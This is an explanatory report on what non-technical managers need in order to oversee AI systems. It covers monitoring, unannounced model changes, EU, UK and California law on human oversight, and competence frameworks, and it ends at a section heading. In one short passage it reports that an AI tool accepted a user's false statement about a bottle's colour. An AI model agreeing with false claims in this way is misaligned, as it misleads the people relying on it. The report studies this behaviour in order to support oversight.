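# What non-technical managers need to oversee AI systems in organisations

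## What does overseeing an AI system involve, and who does it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can step in to reduce its risks. An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Organisations use AI systems to sort mail, rank job applicants, read medical scans and answer customers, and often assign oversight to managers in compliance, IT, data protection or project management. Most of these managers did not build the system and lack the skills to do so, but they know the work it is used for, including what a correct result looks like and who is harmed by a wrong one.

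The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. An overseer is a person explicitly assigned to carry out human oversight, usually an employee of the deployer.

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 messages a month. About 200 are data protection requests, in which people ask for a copy of the data the company holds on them, or want it corrected or deleted. The company must by law answer each one within a month. Some requests are formal letters that cite the statute, while others are a single line at the bottom of a complaint about a late parcel. The company has bought an AI system that reads all incoming messages and flags likely requests for the data protection team. Unflagged messages go to customer service. A software firm provides the system,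 which it built on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text). A third company runs the model on its own servers.

This system can miss a case it should have flagged, such as a deletion request that sits in the customer service queue while the month allowed for answering it runs out. It can also raise a false alarm, for example by flagging a newsletter that mentions a privacy policy. Whoever receives a false alarm sees the mistake and loses a minute. A missed case can put the company in breach of the law, and the data protection team may hear of it only when the sender complains.

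### Why AI needs a different kind of supervision

A conventional mail filter might flag every message that contains a phrase on a list, such as "delete my data". It would make plenty of mistakes too, but anyone could read the list, work out beforehand which messages the filter would catch, and trace each mistake to a missing phrase. The AI system instead learned its behaviour from examples, which produced a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. An overseer therefore finds out what the system does mainly by testing and watching it.

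Its errors are also statistical. The system will get some share of the mail wrong, so a single missed request or correct flag does not show whether it is working well. It is more useful to know how often it errs, on which kinds of mail, and with what consequences. Testing before launch only partly answers these questions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs each time. Tests before release also mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use.

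Overseeing an AI system also involves watching for changes made by the supplier. A hosted language model can change while its name and address stay the same, whereas a new version of ordinary software has a number and the customer can test it before adopting it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, treat this as a problem of supply chain governance. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, they had one model write a database function that passed every test, but the next day its answer failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect that the supplier changed the model without notice, but the failure could also be due to chance, since they also saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another.

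*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers tested 189 access points to language models, run by ten hosting companies, every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent a single letter and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers counted a change only when the average shifted far beyond its usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 access points at seven of the ten companies, and none on the 19 they tested at OpenAI. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

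Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone may download and host, so the count is better evidence about hosting companies than about the leading laboratories' own services. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether answers got worse. Still, the model under the mail company's system may change without notice, and the company can find out whether a change matters for its work only by testing the system on its own mail.

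Suppliers do not always notice problems either. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an account of why the quality of its programming tool, Claude Code, had declined. One cause was an instruction, added on 16 April, to make answers less wordy. Together with other changes, it hurt code quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March. At first, it could hardly tell them from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

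### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, gives the fullest working definition of human oversight. It defines oversight as deliberate work by one or more people who aim to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The risks may arise from the system's processes, its outputs or the context in which it is used. Overseers may have technical support, and the work is often spread over several people and departments. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

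At the mail company, an employee who happens to spot a misrouted request is not an overseer, because oversight in this sense needs a named person with training and a place in the organisation. Oversight applies to the use of the system to find data protection requests. The same language model might be good at drafting replies but bad at finding these requests. A signed checklist is little evidence that oversight works if the company answers requests late as often as before.

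In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes oversight as people supervising the system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the EDPS considers its design deficient and wants it kept out of use until somebody has dealt with the risks.

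Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene. Each action changes the situation, and the next round of monitoring picks up the effect. Suppose the data protection officer reads a sample of unflagged mail and finds several requests that people had written by hand, scanned and attached (monitoring). She considers how many more there may be and what a missed deadline would mean for the senders (assessing risk). She concludes that the company must act (deciding), has all mail with scanned attachments sent to a person, and reports the fault to the provider (intervening). The next sample shows whether the change works. She could also decide not to intervene, as long as this is a deliberate choice.

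The loop has at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone watches individual outputs and can correct or stop them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, overseers look at many cases over days or weeks, then redesign or retrain the system, or change the task, the people or the organisation around it. In the compliance layer, overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations. One of the paper's worked examples is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews and makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is usable and can ignore it. A technician tracks the scores of different groups over time and can stop the system. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them amount to unfair treatment, and can also stop the system. Documenting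 these roles revealed that, with two formally designated overseers, each might leave the matter to the other.

In the mail company, the real-time layer consists of the staff who open the flagged mail. Their work is harder to define than it looks. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 82 student answers that an AI system had already marked, and 20 minutes to oversee the marking, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most of them began to regrade every answer, found that they could not finish, and came away frustrated. One said they had known the task was oversight but had slipped back into old grading habits. Participants said that a clear statement of their role, among other things, would have helped. The group was small and young, and nobody's job depended on the outcome, but a clerk who receives flagged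 mail with no further instruction faces much the same problem.

Non-technical managers mostly work in the systemic and compliance layers. Their role in the systemic layer is less obvious, since Gaube and colleagues fill it largely with developers and technicians. A data protection officer cannot retrain a language model, but she can reroute scanned letters, ask for more staff in customer service, or argue that the system should not handle a certain kind of mail at all. When the software itself needs changing, she needs a way to reach people who can do it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) includes this in the overseer's job, since overseers may stop a system and so bring in others, such as its developers, to adapt it. The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. In a small firm, the data protection officer may open the flagged mails herself.

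### What each manager sees and misses

Monitoring can fail because the overseer never gets the relevant information, does not notice it, or misreads it. Managers often don't get all the information they need because each profession receives a different part of it. Rao and colleagues distinguish several kinds of monitoring, including functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended; operational monitoring, which checks whether the service runs steadily; and compliance monitoring, which checks whether the system follows laws and rules. Compliance monitoring naturally falls to compliance managers and operational monitoring to IT managers, but nobody is responsible by default for functionality monitoring, which for the mail company means checking whether the system still finds the requests.

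The compliance manager sees policies, contracts, risk assessments, audit findings, complaints and a list of requests that the company answered late. That list includes only requests that somebody recognised. If the system misses a request and customer service treats it as an ordinary complaint, no one logs it and it never counts as late. As a result, a system that misses more requests can have fewer late answers on record.

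An IT or service manager watches availability, response times, error logs, support tickets and the provider's release notes, and will know within minutes if the system is down. But a missed request triggers no alarm, because the software processed the mail and returned "no request" in the usual time, without a technical fault. To recognise the error, the manager would have to read the mail and know what counts as a request, which is outside their field.

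The data protection officer, whom EU law obliges many organisations to appoint, knows which personal data the system processes and for what purpose, and people who feel ignored tend to write to her. She is likely to miss what happens after the system is approved. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six German agencies, where separate units or individuals handled data protection, security and accessibility. These had real power, including vetoes, but others called them in at set events, such as a new project, a new type of data or a new stage of deployment. Their involvement generally ended once they had approved a system. Six interviews in one country's public sector cannot establish how common this is. Job advertisements suggest that continuous attention to AI is a small part of privacy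 work in the United States as well. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), an analysis of US privacy postings, reports that security compliance and risk management account for 20.2 percent of them and the monitoring of AI risks for 3.8 percent. Advertisements show what employers ask for, which may differ from how staff spend their time.

The project manager knows the system's origins best, including what the company asked the provider for, what it gave up to meet the budget, and which complaints the first users had. He tends to lose track of the system after handover, when the team disperses and takes its knowledge with it. Some of that knowledge may never reach his colleagues. Several of the officials who spoke to Schmitz and colleagues described relations between project and compliance teams as adversarial, and some reported reducing a project's scope before the compliance team saw it.

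Suppose the hosted model changes one night and the system starts to miss requests written in casual language. The IT manager's figures stay normal, and the compliance manager has a valid assessment on file. Nothing has happened that would involve the data protection officer, and the project manager is busy with another project. Customer service staff see the misrouted emails, but nobody has told them what to look for. Experts at the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring but left the question open. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025), a report on the AI services of Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university, warns that without a dedicated role, governance comes to depend on "whoever happens to notice provider changes". It proposes an AI officer who reports to the institution's leadership.

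The EDPS asks organisations to document roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures, and to review their oversight arrangements whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make the staff's training obsolete. This helps when the provider announces an update. For unannounced updates, the company needs regular checks and people from more than one department to interpret the results. Some of the German officials had worked in steering teams that brought the governance functions into project management, or in informal networks of AI specialists across units. They reported more successful projects and less friction over approvals.

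## What does the law require of the people who oversee AI?

Some laws limit whom organisations can choose to oversee their AI systems. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems and for the organisations that supply or use them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a system processes personal data. The UK and California regulate automated decisions about people through their own privacy laws. Two voluntary frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, also cover staff competence.

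### AI literacy for all staff

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to all providers and deployers, however harmless the system. From February 2025 it required them to take "measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*, 2026). Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The law firm Osborne Clarke compares the two versions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

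The rest of the duty is unchanged. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. An organisation must take account of what its staff already know, the context in which they use the system, and the people it affects. For the mail company, this suggests different training for the data protection team, which opens the flagged mail, and for customer service, which receives whatever the system missed. A single general video about AI for all staff would be a poor fit with the Act's wording.

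The old wording let an authority ask whether staff knew enough, but under the new wording it will mostly ask what the company did to teach them. A company whose clerks took a suitable course but learned little from it is therefore in a safer position than before. The lawmakers say in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones. KI-Campus, a German learning platform, welcomes the result in *EU AI Act* (2026) as a pragmatic adjustment that keeps the duty in place.

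The amendment also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives. The preamble suggests drawing on existing competence frameworks and names two, one for citizens in general and one for primary and secondary schools. Neither framework is an obvious guide to how well, for example, a data protection officer should be able to judge a mail classifier.

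### Overseers of high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 are much more specific about overseers, but they cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Broadly, these are AI systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. Sorting incoming mail is not on the list, so neither article applies to the mail company's current system. Both would apply if the company bought a system to rank job applicants.

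The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (Provimedia, 2026) gives both new dates. According to the amendment's preamble, the dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which had made compliance harder than expected. For products, the Commission can also limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. This power does not cover Article 26.

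Article 14 concerns the design of the system and so falls mainly on the provider. Under its fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, or without looking for any
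- interpret the output correctly, using whatever explanatory tools are available
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

A provider can do much of this with clear instructions, a readable screen and a working off switch. It can do less about automation bias, because a tired reviewer may forget a warning on the screen. The provider also has no say in whom the customer assigns as a reviewer.

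The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to entrust oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The company therefore has to choose specific people, not just a committee or department. Because the article lists competence and training separately, a certificate of attendance should not by itself prove competence. The article does not define "support", but in practice it would have to include time for the work and access to someone who can explain or change the system. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence even though Article 4 no longer requires a sufficient level of literacy from staff in general.

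The company needs that competence to meet its other duties under Article 26. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and, to the extent that it controls the input data, make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the provider designed the ranking system for full CVs, a personnel manager who gives it only the short online form could breach this duty without changing any software. She can prevent this only if she has read the instructions and knows what applicants send in.

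The company must also monitor the system according to those instructions. If it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay, and suspend use. This threshold is low. If the personnel manager notices that the system ranks nearly all applicants over 55 near the bottom, she need not wait for a statistician to prove discrimination, but she does need to know that the pattern matters and whom to call.

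A stricter rule applies to serious incidents, which the company must report immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, these include deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An IT manager would recognise a crash as an incident, but someone who knows employment or data protection law is more likely to recognise unlawful discrimination by a system that has no technical faults.

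Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a supplier hosts the system, the logs may be on its servers, so whoever negotiates the contract should secure access to them beforehand. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them.

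### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the postponement of the AI Act does not affect it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

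A human can therefore take part before the decision, in which case it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, or review an automated decision afterwards at the request of the person affected. Either way, the human must do more than sign off on the decision. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, has consistently held that the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

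The mail system probably falls outside Article 22, because it only routes messages and a person decides what to do about each request. The company must still answer within a month, even if the system misses a request, just as it would if a clerk had lost it.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before any processing likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. This expressly includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, so ranking applicants would normally qualify. The organisation must describe the processing, justify it, assess the risks and set out its safeguards, which is where human oversight usually appears. It must review the assessment when the risk changes. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must also use the provider's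 information in this assessment. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised that the assessment is also the place to examine compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. It gave this advice to the Dutch government in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which covers automated selection in tax returns and benefit applications.

Article 39 of the GDPR lists the tasks of the data protection officer. She advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, including how it assigns responsibilities and trains staff, and advises on the impact assessment when asked. She therefore supervises the oversight arrangements. The article does not make her the overseer of a particular system, and running one could conflict with the independence that the GDPR also requires of her. She must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice,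 but this requirement does not mention AI.

### When human intervention is meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), intervention must contribute to the decision and not be merely symbolic. Time pressure or an unclear system can undermine it. The guidance consists of questions and examples about people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), assessors should weigh all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not receive. One such factor might be a letter explaining a gap in a rejected applicant's career.

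*Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of replies to its consultation on meaningful human intervention, reports that several respondents asked about the legal status of the guidance. The authority presents the guidance as practical help, so an organisation can depart from it but would be wise to have a reason. A few respondents suggested that the data protection officer could help to supervise human intervention inside the organisation.

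Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. The law also became more permissive towards automation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

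The ICO published its updated guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The guidance lists data protection officers and compliance professionals among its intended readers and says it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

In the ICO's report on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Most of the employers the regulator dealt with believed that their hiring tools only supported human decisions. The evidence suggested otherwise, because hiring managers looked closely at high scorers and were unlikely to review the scores or answers of people near the bottom.

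One of the ICO's cases concerns a manager who sees each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. He was trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although he clicked the button himself. A trained manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in some decisions but not others. The people who chose the scoring criteria do not count as meaningful human involvement either, because they chose them long before anyone applied.

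The ICO's findings come from the employers it engaged with and do not establish how common the practice is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. UK law allows this if the employer provides the required safeguards. An employer that instead claims human involvement must ensure that a human is involved in the decision for every applicant.

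### California's definition of human involvement

California has written a similar test into its privacy regulations. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The National Law Review takes this to mean that companies must train their reviewers to interpret the output.

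California's updated privacy regulations were adopted on 24 July 2025 and approved on 22 September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but their requirements for automated decisions begin only on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). The regulations give consumers rights to opt out of such decisions and to obtain information about them.

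An earlier draft of California's rules would have required businesses to identify certain policies, procedures and training in their risk assessments for automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency dropped this duty, and businesses now "may consider" such measures. The agency also deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement. California and the EU have both loosened their general training rules while keeping stricter conditions for the person who is supposed to control a decision.

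Privacy law gives companies a reason to overstate human involvement in decisions. The GDPR, the UK rules and the Californian regulations do not apply their restrictions on automated decisions to a company that can show real human involvement. The AI Act does not create the same incentive, because human oversight is one of the duties for a high-risk system, and a company cannot avoid those duties by adding a reviewer.

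### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within organisations. To conform, an organisation must determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and ensure they have it through education, training or experience. Where they lack it, the organisation should act, for example by training or hiring, and then evaluate whether this worked. It must also keep evidence of competence. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against the standard, but no general law requires certification.

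The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, also published in 2023, is voluntary too and has no certificate. It recommends that organisations train staff and partners in AI risk management, define roles in human oversight, and define, assess and document how operators become proficient with a system. Customers can make either text binding by writing it into a contract.

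### How to measure competence

Both frameworks call for some assessment of people's abilities but let the organisation choose the method and the pass mark. The laws are even less specific. Article 26 of the AI Act does not define when competence is "necessary", and California does not specify how a business should check that a reviewer knows how to interpret an output.

This is reasonable because the person who checks a cancer scan and the person who checks flagged mail need different knowledge, and a single exam for both would test very little. But without any measure of that knowledge, an organisation will tend to record something easy, such as course attendance, and the ICO's hiring manager would have passed on that basis.

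The EDPS checklist for EU institutions proposes a competency matrix for each user role that deals with a critical system, and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's help. It also suggests planting anomalies in the work, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Its suggested indicators include the error detection rate and how often people override the system. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch authority's consultation draft similarly suggested tracking how often assessors reject an output and giving them deliberately misleading cases. The draft also warned against making assessors answerable for the whole process.

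Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. An overseer may never override the system because they are inattentive or because the system is right. Planted cases avoid this problem because the organisation knows the correct answers. But the EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance, and sets no minimum score. If the mail company hides 20 genuine requests among unflagged messages and its reviewer finds 16, no law or standard sets a pass mark for that result. The company has to set one itself, preferably before the test, and be able to defend it to a regulator.

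## What must these managers know and be able to do?

The knowledge and skills an overseer needs depend on the tasks. Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for their oversight loop to work. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. At the mail company, the data protection officer first needs a sample of unflagged messages, say 300. She then has to spot the single line that asks for deletion. If she finds four missed requests, all in scanned letters, she has to judge whether scanning is the cause or the pattern is a coincidence.

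To intervene, the overseer has to be able to act, and there has to be a feasible action to take. The overseer needs permission, skill, willingness and coordination with anyone who shares the job. The officer may have permission to reroute mail but not know how, or may know how but hesitate to burden a busy colleague. Whether an action is feasible depends on its effort and cost, how urgent the problem is, and the harm the intervention could cause. If people read all 10,000 messages, they would catch most of the missed requests, but the company would then have little need for the system.

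Training can improve detection and interpretation, and some of the ability to act, but it cannot give the officer a sample of mail or the staff to read it. CEC European Managers, a federation of managers' associations, similarly argues in *European Managers Put Human Judgement and Responsible Leadership at the Centre* (2026) that managers need enough knowledge to understand the systems they use, but also the authority to challenge recommendations and a part in decisions about introducing those systems.

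### When an overseer is effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person who does the work. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it
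- self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests

An overseer can have causal power without a stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. But if a stop button is broken, or nobody considers her objections, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options". For epistemic access, she needs to know enough to reduce the risk, but she can still be unsure about a good deal. Self-control fails when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, or when she has not slept. Intentions can fail without any malice. For example, a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may neglect the second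 duty when the two conflict.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is needed depends on the system. Together they largely cover competence, which is roughly knowing what to do and being able to do it, so competence is not listed separately. Sterz and colleagues expect expertise in the field to help with epistemic access and sometimes with causal power, whereas training could help with all four, for example by teaching people to notice sooner when their attention slips. An expert in data protection law is as likely as anyone else to be bored by the 200th message. Faas and colleagues relate the same conditions to job design: a stimulating task and some autonomy support self-control, and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

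Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as the conditions for holding a person morally responsible. A company that gives an overseer no information or no power therefore has little ground to blame her afterwards. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These findings concern feelings and offer little evidence about performance, but they suggest that a manager who cannot change anything may also come to feel that she does not understand much.

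The organisation has to provide some of what the conditions require. Managers need six competencies to meet the requirements that depend on their own knowledge and skill.

### Stating what the field requires

A competent manager can say what the system has to get right, in terms that someone outside her field can apply. At the mail company, the data protection officer has to define what counts as a request. "Please delete everything you have on me" clearly counts, but "Where did you get my address?" is less clear, as is a request that a daughter makes for her elderly father. The officer has to settle such cases with examples and counterexamples and say which mistakes matter most, because neither the provider nor the IT manager can do this for her.

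Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed ten executives in Spain about how their companies oversee AI, mostly in pricing, forecasting and marketing. The executives stressed that every goal needs a measurable criterion. In one case, an algorithm that chose hotel photos for online travel agencies too often picked pictures of young girls in swimming pools. The pictures sold rooms but did not suit the brand, so the company adjusted the algorithm. No technical test would have found a fault, because the algorithm's goal was incomplete and did not mention the brand.

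A manager who lacks this competency says that the system should be "accurate" or "compliant" and leaves the rest to the provider. The provider then has to guess what counts as a request, and the company may not find out that the guess was wrong until a customer complains.

### Knowing how AI fails

A manager should know what a language model's mistakes look like, though she does not need to know how it computes its output. A model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so confident wording is no evidence of correctness. Models can also misread messages that any colleague would understand. A bank manager told Salgado-Criado about a customer who wrote "You must be proud of what you just did". The system classified the message as joyful, although the bank was losing the customer. Some models also accept false statements from users. At a conference in November 2026, the president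 of CEC European Managers described asking two AI tools about the colour of a blue bottle. One accepted a false statement about the colour, and the other objected.

Models differ greatly in these respects. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 3,000 questions with open answers. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in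 the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent.

Managers can easily misread the rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. For every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and declined to answer 50. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 58 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declined 37, so its users would get more correct answers but also more wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers of all the models tested, but on the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined.

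A manager who trusts one model therefore cannot assume that she can trust another, even within a product line. Both newer models scored higher overall than their predecessors, but both also guessed more. If the mail company's provider announces an upgrade to a better model, the officer should ask what it is better at. The rates do not measure how many requests the system will miss, because it classifies messages it is given rather than recalling facts. They would matter more if the company also used the model to answer customers' questions about the law. For sorting mail, she could ask whether the system can mark a message as uncertain and pass it to a person, or has to answer yes or no every time.

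People who do not know how AI fails tend to generalise from a few impressive results. Others dismiss the system after a single silly mistake. The executives in Spain had seen people rely too little on a model when it was new and too much once it had worked well for a while.

### Reading test results

Suppose the provider reports that the system classifies 98 percent of messages correctly. Because only 200 of the 10,000 monthly messages are requests, a system that flagged nothing would also reach 98 percent. A competent manager asks for recall, the share of real requests that the system finds, and precision, the share of flagged messages that are real requests. She doesn't need to calculate either, but she should be able to say what a low value would mean for her department.

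She also looks at where the numbers come from. The provider may have tested the system on another company's mail, in which customers wrote in one language and rarely attached anything. If a programmer decided which messages counted as requests, the data protection officer might disagree with many of those decisions. The provider may also have tested a version of the model that the company no longer uses, or the average may be good even though the system does poorly on some kinds of mail, such as scanned letters.

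Sometimes the most important figure is missing from a report because nobody could measure it. Salgado-Criado gives the example of recruitment, where a company never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done. A report that lists no wrongly rejected applicants therefore gives managers no reason to believe there were none.

If a manager cannot read results, it usually shows in how she passes them on. She copies the provider's percentage into her board report without saying what it is a percentage of.

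### Weighing risk

To weigh a risk, a manager has to judge how likely an error is, how bad it would be and for whom. At the mail company, a missed request is usually worse than a false alarm, and some missed requests do more harm than others. A customer who wants an old newsletter subscription removed will probably be annoyed by a delay. If a woman asks the company to delete her new address from an account that her violent former husband can open, she may be in danger. The system can't be relied on to treat these requests differently unless somebody has planned for such cases.

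The executives who spoke to Salgado-Criado considered both the size of a single decision and the combined effect of many small ones. A small pricing error hardly matters to a shop unless it is repeated across the whole range. They asked for more human involvement when a decision is hard to reverse. They also said that an AI system often serves one interest, typically revenue, while the overseer has to consider customers too.

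Intervening also carries risks. If the officer sends all scanned mail to a person, she may delay an urgent complaint that has nothing to do with data protection. Managers who cannot weigh these risks often ask for a system that makes no mistakes. No provider can deliver one, and the managers still have not decided how many missed requests the company would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

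### Questioning suppliers and specialists

An overseer has to learn much of what she needs to know from other people. The data protection officer can ask the provider which kinds of mail the system handles worst, what it does with an attachment it cannot open, who can change the model, and whether the company will hear about a change beforehand. She can ask her own IT department similar questions. She must be able to recognise when she has not had an answer. A provider that replies "We use a state-of-the-art model" has not explained how the system handles scanned letters. If it says "our customers are very satisfied", she still does not know how many requests those customers miss without noticing.

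A technical explanation of the system's output is not always enough either. Gaube and colleagues point to research in which explanations and transparency did not guarantee that people understood a system or could intervene reliably. If the software highlights the word "delete" in a flagged message, the clerk sees one reason for the flag but learns nothing about the requests that do not contain the word. A manager can check an explanation by asking the specialist to predict what the system will do with five messages from last week, and then trying them.

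Managers who lack this competency hold short, friendly meetings in which nobody asks what an abbreviation means or questions the supplier's slides before filing them. A regulator is then the first to ask a difficult question.

### Deciding and recording the decision

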